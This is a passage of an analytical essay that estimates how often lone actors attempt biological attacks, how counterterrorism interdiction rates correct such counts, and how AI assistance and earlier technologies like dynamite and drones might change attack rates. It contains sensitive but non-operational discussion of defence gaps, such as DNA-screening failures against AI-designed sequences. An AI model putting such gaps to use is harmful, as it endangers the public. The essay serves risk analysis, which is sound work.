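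Righetti bases a list of relevant beliefs on one of the two. Some apocalyptic groups think the world must end so that it can be saved. Some people hate humanity, or believe that ending life would end suffering. Some radical environmentalists want industry to collapse or the population to shrink, and a few have written that they would welcome a new disease. Righetti adds that followers of some extreme ideologies have already experimented with AI.

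A lone actor may also find indiscriminate killing easier to accept than a group would, because they have fewer allies to lose. Novelty might attract someone who wants to shock the world, even though it puts off a cautious organisation.

The actual cases are less clear than the beliefs. Of the 15 in Torres's work, Righetti treats only about three as close matches: Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber"; Seiichi Endo of Aum Shinrikyo; and Eric Harris, who carried out a school shooting in 1999 and wrote that he hated humans. Righetti would add Bruce Ivins, but if Ivins sent the anthrax letters to win support for a vaccine programme, he is unlikely to have wanted to end the world. These four cases are better evidence that some people will kill strangers than that any of the four men would have chosen to cause an epidemic.

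### Putting a number on intent

Righetti estimates the rate of attempts in four ways. The table gives each result in attempts per million people a year. Two of the figures need correcting or qualifying.

| Evidence | Rate in Righetti's main text | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN cases | About 0.01 | Plots that nobody noticed |
| Other rare violence, especially plots against US presidents | About 0.1 | Any direct link to biological weapons |
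| Extremist beliefs | At least 0.00002–0.01 | Attackers without an ideology |
| Survey, for science and engineering graduates | At most 0.01–100 | Any record to check the answers against |

The CBRN figure can come from either of two counts. START's database contains 13 events since the early 1990s in which an individual pursued a biological agent other than a toxin. If half of those people had degrees, that is 6.5 cases among roughly 21 million science and engineering graduates over thirty years, or 0.01 per million a year. Rose Hadshar instead reviewed cases to estimate how many people would have pursued a pandemic agent if it had been feasible, and arrived at about 2.5 cases since 1970, or 0.002 per million a year. The higher count includes people who may have wanted to poison only a few victims, and the lower one depends on guesses about what dead or imprisoned people would have done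 in other circumstances.

The figure of 0.1 for presidential assassination plots appears to be an error. Righetti's main text divides 32 plots by 400 million person-years. The plots span nearly eighty years, but 400 million person-years covers the American adult population for only a little over two. The appendix gives the right result, one plot per 400 million adults a year, or 0.0025 per million adults a year. The corrected figure is near the lower end of the CBRN range of 0.002 to 0.01, not ten times its upper end.

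Another comparison is with mass shootings. The US had 845 between 1976 and 2018, including 158 in public, or about 0.015 public shootings per million adults a year. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer, which would put it below 0.0015. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the shootings were completed attacks and the estimate is for attempts. We don't know how many people plan a shooting for a month and then drop the idea.

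The method based on beliefs starts with the size of online communities. Righetti compares forums for misanthropes, "deep ecologists" and believers in an imminent apocalypse with mainstream political forums whose wider support is known from polls. The comparison suggests that about 0.2% of American adults hold a belief that could, in an extreme form, justify an epidemic. Righetti then assumes that:

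- between 2% and 8% of them hold the extreme form, or up to four times as many if extremism is commoner among people with such unusual views;
- between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of those extremists act violently each year, a range based mainly on jihadists and the far right;
- between 10% and 50% of the violent ones try to cause a pandemic.

The median result is one attempt every ten years among 210 million adults, or about 0.0005 per million a year. Righetti treats this result as a lower bound because the method leaves out people who want to kill before they have a reason. I think it could also be too high.

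 Jihadist and far-right movements recruit, train and encourage their followers, and a forum for misanthropes mostly does not.

Survey estimates are far higher. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters what share of various groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon. Righetti interprets the typical answers as implying about 10 per million among people with specialist training and 0.1 per million among others. Two respondents' answers implied one person in a thousand. That rate would mean 150 attempts a year among the roughly 150,000 people worldwide with doctorates in laboratory biology. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question and treats the survey estimates as an upper bound.

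In the final model, Righetti assumes 0.3 attempts a year per million people with these doctorates, 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 per million people in the rest of the population, with a range of about ten times either way for the first two groups. The appendix, however, gives a rate of one in a billion for any given person, or 0.001 per million, which is a thirtieth of the final model's rate for graduates. With 20 million graduates, the appendix's rate implies 0.02 attempts a year, or one every fifty years, while the final model's rate implies 0.6 a year.

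The higher figure is hard to get from the corrected reference classes alone. It makes more sense as an allowance for attempts that never became public, which Righetti worries about. The model's rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year across all three groups, or nearly 80 in thirty years. Even if all 13 events in START's database were attempts to cause an epidemic, these rates would mean that five in six attempts went unnoticed. That is possible, given how large the gap seems to be for ricin, but using these rates means relying mostly on unobserved attempts.

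### How long they would keep trying

One reason an attempt might leave no trace is that the person soon gives up. Righetti estimates that each doubling of the time required loses about half of the people who are still trying, so that

share willing to continue for m months ≈ 1 / m

among those who would give at least one month. The table sets this beside two sets of case studies that Hadshar compiled. The case-study figures are mostly minimums, because many of the plots ended in arrest.

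| Time spent | Righetti's estimate (90% interval) | 13 CBRN plots | 14 lone-actor plots, mostly with explosives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% (20–60%) | 46% | 67% |
| 6 months | 16% (7–40%) | 38% | 33% |
| 12 months | 8% (2–30%) | 23% | 7% |
| 24 months | 4% (1–20%) | 8% | 7% |

Righetti's central estimates are mostly lower than the case studies suggest, reasonably so, because people who quit after six weeks rarely get into a list of terrorist plots and the lists therefore overrepresent those who persist. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at ordinary commitments. In one study, fewer than half of the participants were still keeping their New Year's resolutions after six months, even though resolutions such as dieting require no secrecy and carry no risk of prison.

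How much AI could matter depends partly on how long people would keep trying. Righetti combines the survey's answers on persistence and laboratory success, and finds that 63% of the expected successes among graduates come from the few who would work for at least a year. An AI assistant that helped only these people would not help most of those who try. If an assistant shortened a twelve-month task to three months, however, the share patient enough to finish would rise from 8% to 32%, even if people's desire to do harm stayed the same.

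The estimate assumes that specialists and novices are equally persistent. Righetti notes that specialists might persist longer because they have more reason to expect success. Novices with a good AI adviser could also persist longer if they could see that they were making progress.

### Does a larger pool mean more danger?

Toby Ord's argument about biotechnology depends on how many people have access to it. In the interview that Thorstad quotes, Ord says that spreading the technology could make the pool of people that might include an omnicidal person "thousands or millions of times larger". In *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord argues more generally that as more people gain access to a technique, the chance that one of them has malign intent grows. His main example of such intent is Aum Shinrikyo.

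Thorstad denies that Aum wanted to destroy humanity. He also thinks that even if it did, this would be evidence only about motives, whereas Ord needs to show that wider access will give such groups the means to cause an existential catastrophe. When Ord asks what will happen once a group like Aum is among those able to cause one, Thorstad replies that a question is not an argument. He also cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who list the idea that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks among the "myths" about synthetic biology.

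One reader of Thorstad's post replied that Ord's estimate runs to 2100. Amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it is now, and nobody could have empirical evidence of that yet. This reasonably answers the complaint that evidence is lacking, but it doesn't support any particular number, including Ord's one in thirty.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "the pool". Ord refers to people with access to a technique, and Thorstad objects that access to one technique doesn't make someone able to carry out an attack. The argument is much stronger if the pool means people who can complete every step, but it still needs evidence that this pool is growing.

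Even then, the danger grows in proportion to the pool only if the newcomers are as likely to try as the people already in it:

attempts per year = (specialists × their rate) + (newcomers × their rate)

Suppose everyone with a doctorate in laboratory biology can already carry out an attack, and AI gives all 20 million science and engineering graduates the same ability. The pool of people able to attack becomes about 134 times larger. At Righetti's rates, their attempts rise from 0.045 to 0.645 a year, only about 14 times as many, because Righetti thinks graduates are a tenth as likely to try as the doctorate holders. If Robert Wiblin is right that a long scientific career selects for stable people, the newcomers would be more likely to try than the doctorate holders, and attempts would grow more than 134-fold.

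A risk can also stay small after being multiplied many times. At 0.03 attempts per million able people per year, a thousand able people would produce one attempt every 33,000 years on average, and a million would produce one every 33 years. Dario Amodei has written that if many malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". That is true of any rate above zero that stays constant for long enough, so it is more useful to estimate how long it would take.

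### When ability changes intent

So far the calculation has treated the wish to attack and the ability to do it as separate. They probably affect each other.

Righetti gives specialists a higher rate because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and have a better chance of succeeding. Somebody who expects a project to take a year and have a 1% chance of success is less likely to start it than somebody who expects it to take three months and have a 20% chance. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed also worried more about sophisticated actors than novices, and the article gives a disgruntled virology postdoc as an example. But Steph Batalis told Transformer that people who have the skills do not necessarily want to use them.

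Reviewers of Righetti's model disagreed about whether people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicals. Four broadly argued that they are, for example because they tend to be better off and less drawn to religious extremism. Two argued the opposite, and one suggested that the personalities common among high-level scientists might make them more susceptible. If the four are right, Righetti's rates for specialists are too high and the present risk is lower than the model implies. A larger share of any future risk would then come from people who could carry out an attack only because of AI.

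By the same reasoning about effort and reward, more people may think an attempt worthwhile if an AI assistant makes success more likely. Righetti doubles the rate of attempts for people without a laboratory-biology doctorate, which turns an elevenfold rise in laboratory success among graduates into a 22-fold rise in attacks. Three reviewers thought raising the rate was too speculative, while another expected the rate to rise most among graduates. Nobody has measured the effect, so doubling the rate and leaving it unchanged are both guesses.

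Some of the extra attempts would come from people who would otherwise have used another weapon. Even if all 32 abandoned CBRN plots known to START had gone ahead, the number of attacks and attempted attacks in its database would have risen by only 11%, from 284 to 316. The larger unknown is how many people never considered a CBRN weapon because getting one seemed impossible. Transformer asks whether the average American mass shooter, a man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise, would choose a biological weapon over a gun if he could.

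If somebody who would otherwise have shot ten people tried to cause an epidemic instead, he would probably fail, and fewer people might die that year. But Righetti puts the mean toll of an epidemic that takes off at 2.5 million deaths, so the switch raises the expected number of deaths if his chance of causing one is more than one in 250,000.

Interest could also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Heavy news coverage of a dangerous virus might give people the idea of using one as a weapon, just as some studies find that reports of suicides and shootings lead to imitation. COVID-19 was a large test of this. In 2022 research that Righetti cites, John Parachini and Rohan Gunaratna found little sign that the pandemic made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. But both groups have followers to protect, so their reaction is weak evidence of how a loner would react.

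## Correcting for counterterrorism and other defences

The police stop some attackers before they hurt anyone, so a list of completed attacks understates how often people try. By how much depends on the interdiction rate, the share of serious attempts that the authorities or others stop. If i is the interdiction rate, then

observed rate = attempt rate × (1 − i)

attempt rate = observed rate / (1 − i)

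Suppose that people start 20 serious attempts a year and the authorities stop 90% of them, leaving two attacks. An analyst who sees the two attacks and knows the interdiction rate can divide 2 by 0.1 to recover the 20 attempts. If the interdiction rate then falls to 80%, four attacks get through. The number of attacks has doubled, although nobody has become more willing to attack. (Some attempts that nobody stops will fail anyway, but this lowers both numbers in the same proportion.)

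The same ten-point fall in the interdiction rate matters much less where defences are weak. With 20 attempts, a drop from 50% to 40% would raise the number of attacks only from ten to 12. When the rate is high, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated number of attempts. Two observed attacks imply 20 attempts if 90% are stopped, and 40 if 95% are.

When an event has never happened, the analyst has to correct an estimate instead of a count. The Jeffreys prior gave a 1% yearly chance of a terrorist epidemic after fifty years without one. If defences stopped 80% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, that would imply about one such attempt every 20 years. This figure depends on the prior as much as the 1% did.

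### How many plots the authorities stop

For the United States, a reasonable starting figure for the share of terrorist plots foiled is about 80%. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood et al., 2011) searched public sources for plots against American targets outside war zones between 1999 and 2009 and found 86. Of these, 18 reached execution, and the authorities or members of the public foiled the other 68 (79%).

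This rate applies only to plots that aimed to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Strom and colleagues left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental groups, none of which was stopped in advance. Including them would have cut the rate to 31% at most. The 18 executed plots include some that hurt nobody, such as the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, when the bomb failed to detonate.

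A plot can also fail without police intervention. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl 2011) lists 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against Americans from 1987 to October 2010. Outsiders thwarted 128, 15 failed during the attempt, the plotters called off nine, and the cause of the other 24 is unclear. The list leaves out successful attacks, so it cannot be used to calculate an interdiction rate, but it does suggest that counting every failure as an interdiction would be a mistake.

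Dahl later worked with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson on a dataset that separates the two kinds of failure. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) counts a plot as "failed" if the plotters made a mistake or changed their minds, and as "foiled" if somebody intervened. Of 121 jihadist plots against the American homeland between 1993 and 2017, 82% were wholly or partly foiled. Fifteen succeeded completely and another ten had some success. The 82% figure only mildly confirms the earlier 79%, because both studies used public sources and must share many plots.

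Plots by people acting alone are foiled less often. Nearly 30% of the 35 lone-actor plots in *Building on Clues* reached execution, compared with 16% of plots by groups. START found that 63% of actual or possible "lone wolves" had some success, but it reserves that label for people who had no face-to-face contact with anyone they took for a fellow jihadist. That rules out somebody who confided in an undercover officer, so the definition excludes many of the people who got caught. For a lone actor in the ordinary sense, a foiling rate of 70% is probably a better starting point than 80%, which lowers the correction from a factor of five to 3.3.

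Most of the foiled plotters revealed themselves to other people. In Dahl's data, informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of the 89 domestic plots that outsiders thwarted, while intercepted communications helped stop 11. Plots were also often discovered early. Of the 114 plots for which START could establish the stage of discovery, 61 came to light when the plotters had done little more than communicate their intent.

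### Were the foiled plots dangerous?

Dividing by 1 − i gives the number of attacks that would have happened without interdiction only if the foiled plots were as likely to work as those that weren't foiled. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart think most were not. *Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11* (Mueller and Stewart, 2012) reviews 50 cases of Islamist extremists who targeted the United States. The researchers who wrote up the cases mostly described the plotters with words like "incompetent", "amateurish" and "unrealistic". One man threw a firebomb at the wrong house, found the recruitment office he wanted to attack closed, fired at another one, and took a wrong turn while escaping. FBI operatives were involved in nearly half of the cases. Mueller and Stewart accept that a few plotters might have done serious damage if left alone.

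The table applies this objection to the 86 plots in *Building on Clues*. It counts all 18 executed plots and varies the assumption about how many of the 68 foiled plots would have gone ahead if nobody had stopped them.

| Foiled plots that would have gone ahead | Interdiction rate among viable plots | Executed plots without interdiction, as a multiple of the actual number |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79% | 4.8 |
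| Half | 65% | 2.9 |
| One in five | 43% | 1.8 |
| One in ten | 27% | 1.4 |

If Mueller and Stewart are right, the lower rows are closer to the truth, and the raw count greatly overstates how many attacks the police have prevented. An estimate of AI misuse should still include the inept plotters, because a capable AI model might supply the competence they lacked.

Their other argument concerns money. According to Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before September 11. They asked how many attacks the country would have to face, in the absence of all defences, for this to be worthwhile:

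attacks needed per year = yearly cost / (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

Suppose the extra spending removes half the risk. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 cost roughly $500 million, so the spending would break even at 300 such attacks a year. For attacks as costly as September 11, at about $200 billion each, it would break even at three every four years. Mueller and Stewart consider these rates implausibly high, since the 54 Islamist cases they knew of by then had led to 19 deaths in twelve years. They reached a similar conclusion in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), where the break-even point was 1,667 attacks a year at $100 million each.

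The answer could be different for an epidemic. Righetti values 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that price, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost $20 trillion, and the break-even rate would be 0.75% a year, or one epidemic every 133 years. Righetti estimates the risk from lone actors without AI assistance at 0.15% a year with present defences. If those defences halve the risk, the rate without them would be 0.3%, which is still too low to justify the spending. In Righetti's scenario with strong AI assistance, the same reasoning gives about 2%, which is more than enough. This still does not justify the existing budget, because most of it is spent on threats other than epidemics.

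### Plots that never began

*40 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano and Zuckerman, 2011), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, takes the lack of another large attack as proof that counterterrorism works. A shortage of competent terrorists would have produced the same result, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence for either explanation.

A better reply to Mueller and Stewart is that no count includes deterred plots, because somebody who looks at a guarded building and goes home leaves nothing for a researcher to find. The interdiction correction also misses these people, because it recovers only attempts that somebody started. Mueller and Stewart have a good answer to the related claim that agencies have secretly foiled many large plots, but it doesn't cover people who never began. They point out that agencies usually publicise their successes, and that when the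 *Washington Post* reporter Dana Priest asked officials for even general examples of undisclosed ones, she received none.

Aircraft hijacking offers some of the clearest evidence that defences deter attempts. According to Landes's *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, there were 124 hijackings of American aircraft between 1968 and 1972. There was one in 1973, when American airports installed metal detectors, and there were ten in the next three years. *Testing a Rational Choice Model* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) found that new attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. A defence can therefore reduce the attempt rate as well as the share of attempts that succeed. In the earlier example, if the fall in interdiction from 90% to 80% also encouraged ten more people to try, six attacks would succeed instead of four.

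Some would-be hijackers seem to have switched to other kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to test how six policies affected different types of attack. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages rose. Stronger embassy defences reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations.

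A shift from hijackings to other kinds of attack may have cancelled out the gain from tighter airport security, at least in the number of attacks. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, summarises a 2006 meta-analysis of five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security led to about 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, with no statistically significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, and none covered measures adopted after 2001. The totals also count every attack equally, regardless of the number of victims.

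Substitution affects the two main uses of a biological base rate differently. If defences lead a would-be poisoner to turn to bombs, an analyst estimating the chance of a biological attack can treat that as a success, but one estimating total deaths from terrorism has to count the bombing. Attackers could also switch from bombs to biological weapons if AI made biological weapons easier to produce while the police kept a close watch on explosives.

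### Defences against biological attacks

Only seven of the 86 plots in *Building on Clues* involved CBRN weapons, so the 80% figure comes almost entirely from plans for bombings, shootings and assassinations. A biological attacker faces some of the same police work and several further obstacles, and all of these have helped keep the historical count low.

| Defence | Where it acts | Present state |
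|---|---|---|
| Pathogen controls | Before an attacker obtains an agent | US law restricts who may hold listed pathogens and toxins; rules differ between countries |
| DNA-order screening | When somebody orders genetic material | Many suppliers check orders; as of 2025, government guidelines had no legal force and practice varied |
| Controls on equipment | While an attacker sets up a laboratory | Few, because most of the equipment has ordinary uses |
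| Police and intelligence | At any point before release | Effective against people who talk; limited oversight of private laboratories |
| Public health | After release | Can limit an outbreak, but cannot prevent the first infections |

Righetti's 2025 review is the source for the middle three rows, except the point about people who talk. It rates DNA screening as a medium obstacle and detection by the police as a low to medium one. Local officials found an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, because of a breach of building rules, and had not known that it was a biological laboratory. Righetti also cites research that found an average of 1,900 days between lone actors' first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for groups, although it is unclear how much they did in that time.

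In Righetti's model, defences and other practical obstacles stop about a third of the people with laboratory-biology doctorates who could make a virus, and about two-thirds of everyone else who could make one. (The report's summary table gives 67% for the specialists and 33% for the rest as the share "caught or stopped", but its detailed estimates treat these figures as the share who get through.) Some of those stopped fail because they cannot set up a working laboratory, so the interdiction rate must be lower still. Using the 80% figure from the record of bomb plots would make present defences against biological attacks look stronger than Righetti thinks they are.

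Public health is the last line of defence, and its performance against COVID-19 was mixed. Vaccines reached the public within a year of the virus's discovery, a record, but millions of people died. Public health is also the only defence in the table that works equally well whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate.

### How AI could change the defences

Police catch plotters mainly through other people, and AI could reduce plotters' need for help from others. In 12 of the 68 foiled plots in *Building on Clues*, the first clue came when a plotter tried to recruit an undercover agent or informant. If the plotters in those 12 cases had worked alone and gone ahead, the number of executed plots would have risen from 18 to 30, and the interdiction rate would have fallen from 79% to 65%. This is an extreme case, since many plotters wanted weapons or accomplices that a chatbot cannot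 provide. Still, AI could increase the number of attacks in this way without improving anyone's technical skill.

AI also makes DNA screening harder. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), an article about a RAND report from August 2026, describes a test in which screening tools failed to flag some AI-designed sequences reliably. The researchers then patched the weakness. Defenders may be able to keep doing this, but only if they find each weakness before attackers do and suppliers install the fix.

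But a person who asks an AI model for help may reveal a plan to the company that runs it. The RAND analysts propose pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, because a pattern may be visible only in the combined information. Software could also help investigators handle large volumes of information. The FBI was following up more than 5,000 terrorism tips a day when Mueller and Stewart wrote, and Strom and colleagues recommended automated searches of emergency-call records for clues that officers had missed.

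The RAND report sets out nine overlapping defences against events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The hardest would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. Cutting off information and materials might stop a poorly trained individual, but it would mostly fail against a state. The analysts think other countries have to deter states instead. An interdiction rate for lone actors should therefore not be applied to state programmes, or vice versa.

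### Counting each defence once

A base rate of completed attacks already includes the effect of past defences. An analyst who sees two attacks a year and multiplies by 0.1 to allow for 90% interdiction will get 0.2, which is ten times too low. The only adjustment needed is for changes in the defences:

new rate = old rate × (1 − new i) / (1 − old i)

An analyst who starts from attempts does need to apply the full interdiction rate, once.

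DNA screening is easy to count twice, because it could lower either the share of people able to make a weapon or the share whom nobody stops. Righetti avoids this by defining laboratory success as success in a working laboratory without interference, and putting screening, supplies and the police in a separate factor. Similarly, if participants in a trial of AI assistance used a model that refused dangerous requests, the result already reflects that safeguard, so it should not be counted again. Public health measures affect the chance that an outbreak spreads and the number of deaths, so they should be counted there and not in the interdiction rate.

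Keeping the factors separate does not make them independent. Somebody skilled and patient enough to make a virus is probably better than average at avoiding mistakes elsewhere, so the right calculation is

P(makes the virus) × P(gets past the defences, given that they made it)

Righetti raises the second probability for this reason, especially for novices. The same problem arises when defences are combined. Two defences that each stop 80% of attackers will together let through 4% if they work independently, but 20% if both stop the same careless people.

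## Checking how earlier technologies changed terrorism

To estimate the risk of AI misuse from past attacks, a forecaster needs a figure for how much AI will multiply the rate of attacks or their death toll. The forecaster can compare that figure with what happened when terrorists gained access to earlier technologies. Dynamite is a popular comparison. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) discusses *Power to the People* (2020), a book by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin about how terrorists adopt new technology. In the introduction, the historian Randall Law calls AI, drones and 3D printers the twenty-first-century equivalents of dynamite.

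### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 to give industry an explosive more powerful than gunpowder and safer than nitroglycerine. Armies found it unsuitable for artillery, but mining and railway companies bought it in large amounts. Competitors soon sold as many as 125 varieties, and governments were reluctant to restrict a product that industry wanted.

Terrorists took more than a decade to make much use of dynamite. In December 1880 the anarchist Carlo Cafiero wrote that rebels should use any weapon outside the law. *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* describes this as one of the most famous definitions of propaganda by the deed, the idea that violent acts spread revolution. Tsar Alexander II was killed in March 1881. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of Cronin's book, describes the killing as an early use of dynamite. Irish nationalists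 known as Fenians began bombing British cities the same year.

The know-how spread through cheap newspapers and pamphlets, and in person. According to History Ireland's *The dynamiters*, one Fenian faction ran a "dynamite school" in Brooklyn under a supposed Russian expert, Professor Mezzeroff, whose real name was Richard Rodgers. The faction's attacks were still amateurish.

Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings, the vast majority of them within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This fits the idea that easier access to explosives leads to more attacks. But manufacturers had good reason to build near mines and industrial cities, where labour disputes also drew people to anarchism, so access may explain only part of the pattern.

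The American figures show how unreliable these counts are. Hammes reports 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists in the United States between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. The same review cites a 1908 *New York Times* report of one bombing a month in Chicago alone. Either ordinary criminals planted most of the Chicago bombs, or the national count is much too low.

Dynamite did not obviously make attacks deadlier, at least at first.

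| Attack | Explosive | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1858: attempt on Napoleon III | Home-made "Orsini bombs", before dynamite | 8 | 156 |
| Clerkenwell, London, 1867 | Gunpowder | 12 | 120 |
| Whole Fenian campaign in Britain, 1881–85 | Dynamite and others | 4 | 86 |
| Barcelona opera house, 1893 | Orsini-type bombs | 20 to 30 or more | At least 50 |
| Wall Street, New York, 1920 | Dynamite in a wagon | 38 | Hundreds |

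The Paris figures and the higher Barcelona figure come from *Radical Warfare's First "Superweapon"* (Crossland, 2021). The lower Barcelona figure comes from the magazine *Overland*. Crossland notes that attackers kept using Orsini's design for decades after more powerful explosives became available, because it was easy to make and carry.

Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, calculates that anarchists killed at least 160 people outside Russia between 1880 and 1914, or about five a year. That total includes victims of guns and daggers. The attacks that frightened governments most were the killings of seven monarchs and heads of state or government between 1894 and 1912, and anarchists carried out all seven with guns or blades rather than dynamite.

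Russian revolutionaries had used explosives since at least 1881, but anarchist terrorism began there only with the revolution of 1905, when central authority temporarily collapsed. Jensen cites an estimate that anarchists committed at least half of the 4,000 political murders of 1906 and 1907, or at least 1,000 a year, which is more than 200 times the average for the rest of the world. The breakdown of the state explains this surge much better than access to dynamite does.

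States responded with laws and policing. In 1883 Britain passed an explosives law and set up Special Branch, a police unit against political violence. Germany, Austria and Belgium had passed similar laws by 1886. European governments met in Rome in 1898 for the first international conference on terrorism, where police delegates agreed in secret meetings to share more information.

Hammes credits regulation with reducing dynamite bombings in Europe, and says that they continued in the United States, which failed to regulate, until the country dealt with the social causes. The dates don't fit this well. By Jensen's account the 1890s were far more violent than the 1880s, when several of the laws were already in force. Jensen thinks that good intelligence prevented some attacks, but gives more weight to the growth of trade unions and socialist parties, which offered discontented workers in Italy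 and France another outlet. Spain passed special laws against anarchists in 1894 and 1896, and its anarchists kept killing people, partly in revenge for police cruelty. (Spain also executed a paid police informer, Joan Rull, for planting bombs that he was supposed to be helping the police find. A count of bombings from this period therefore includes some that the police indirectly paid for.)

### Seven later cases

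The table gives rough dates and figures for later technologies and tactics. "Access" marks when ordinary people could first obtain the tool, or when the tactic's components first existed.

| Case | Access | First notable use | Change in frequency | Deaths per attack | Defensive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and truck bombs | About 1908 | 1947, after about 40 years | Rare until the 1970s, then common | From none to several hundred | Barriers, vehicle searches |
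| Suicide bombing | No new tool needed | Early 1980s | About 8 times in two decades | Up to 30 times other attacks | Checkpoints, intelligence |
| Online bomb manuals | 2010, for *Inspire* magazine | 2013, after 3 years | At most about 3 times, from all causes | No clear change | Removal of material, prosecutions |
| Vehicle ramming | About 1908 | Mostly since the 2010s, after a century | A cluster in 2016–17 | Usually few; 86 in Nice | Bollards |
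| Commercial drones | About 2010–13 | 2016, after 3 to 6 years | 47 times in two years, in Mexico | Usually few | Jamming |
| 3D-printed guns | 2013 | 2019, after 6 years | A handful of attacks | Lower than with bought guns | Laws on home-made guns |
| Airliners as weapons | Early 1980s, when both component tactics existed | 2001, after about 20 years | One day, with no successful repeat | Nearly 3,000 from four aircraft | Locked cockpits, resistance by passengers |

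Vehicles greatly increased the toll of the worst bombings. In 1947, the Zionist paramilitary group Lehi killed four people with a truck bomb at a police station in Haifa. Later truck bombs killed 241 American service members in Beirut in 1983 and 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. But the vehicle bomb under the World Trade Center in 1993 killed six, and one in Times Square in 2010 failed to explode. START now lists more than 88,000 bombings of all kinds since 1970. Live Science's *New Database Debunks Terrorism Myths*, an older summary of the same database, reports that most terrorist attacks kill nobody and only about 1% kill 25 or more. Better explosives and delivery seem to have changed the deadliest attacks much more than the typical one.

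Suicide bombing shows the largest sustained rise in deaths per attack, although it depends on a willing attacker and not on a new device. The political scientist Robert Pape counted 31 suicide attacks in the 1980s, 104 in the 1990s and 53 in 2000 and 2001 alone. The yearly rate therefore rose from about 3 to 26. Leaving out September 11, these attacks were 3% of all terrorist attacks from 1980 to 2001 but caused 48% of the deaths, so each killed about 30 times as many people as other attacks did:

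(48% / 3%) / (52% / 97%) ≈ 30

Some of that difference must come from the groups involved, because organisations that could recruit suicide bombers could often also build larger bombs and choose more crowded targets.

Online manuals are the closest older equivalent to AI advice. Al-Qaeda's magazine *Inspire* published bomb instructions in 2010, and according to Hammes, the brothers who killed three people in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing used them. Jihadist attacks in the West rose about threefold in the 2010s, but Islamic State's propaganda and the war in Syria contributed to this, and many of the attackers used knives or vehicles, which require no manual. The manuals therefore caused at most a threefold rise in attacks.

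Ramming attacks had been possible for a century before they became common. After Islamic State urged followers to attack with vehicles, a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice in 2016 and killed 86 people, and another man killed eight the same way in New York in 2017. These attacks became common because the idea spread, not because vehicles became easier to obtain. The date a technology arrives can therefore be a poor guide to when people will misuse it.

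Drones spread faster. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) describes how Islamic State began using them for surveillance in 2014 and for attacks by 2016, and how other armed groups copied it. On one day in 2017, Islamic State flew about 70 drone missions against Iraqi forces and almost stopped them from moving. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023. Mexico's total homicides fell slightly over those years. The cartels had added drones to a conflict that was already killing tens of thousands of people a year, so a count of drone attacks alone would give a badly misleading picture of the violence.

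3D-printed guns have so far worked poorly for attackers. A gunman who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019 carried homemade guns, some with printed parts. They jammed repeatedly, and he killed two people. Seven months earlier, a gunman with weapons he had bought killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand.

The September 11 attacks required no new invention. *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (Rasmussen and Hafez, 2010) reports on a workshop whose participants saw the attacks as a combination of two older tactics, hijacking and suicide bombing. Governments had assumed that hijackers would keep hostages alive to bargain with, and did not expect them to fly the aircraft. Passengers on the fourth plane abandoned that assumption the same morning, when they learned what had happened to the other planes and fought back. Counting inventions would not have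 warned anyone about the attacks, but the surprise they relied on was very hard to reuse.

### Which technologies terrorists adopt

Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* distinguishes between closed and open technological revolutions. In a closed one, such as the development of nuclear weapons, states and scientific elites control access. In an open one, anybody can buy the technology and find new uses for it. Cronin thinks the present digital revolution is open, like the one that produced dynamite, and so expects terrorists to experiment more than they did in the twentieth century.

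According to *Power to the People*, terrorists and insurgents prefer weapons that are cheap, accessible, simple, portable, easy to hide and reliably effective. They also value weapons that suit many situations, work well with other technologies and have symbolic power. Cronin finds that they have usually adapted widely used technology instead of adopting the most advanced.

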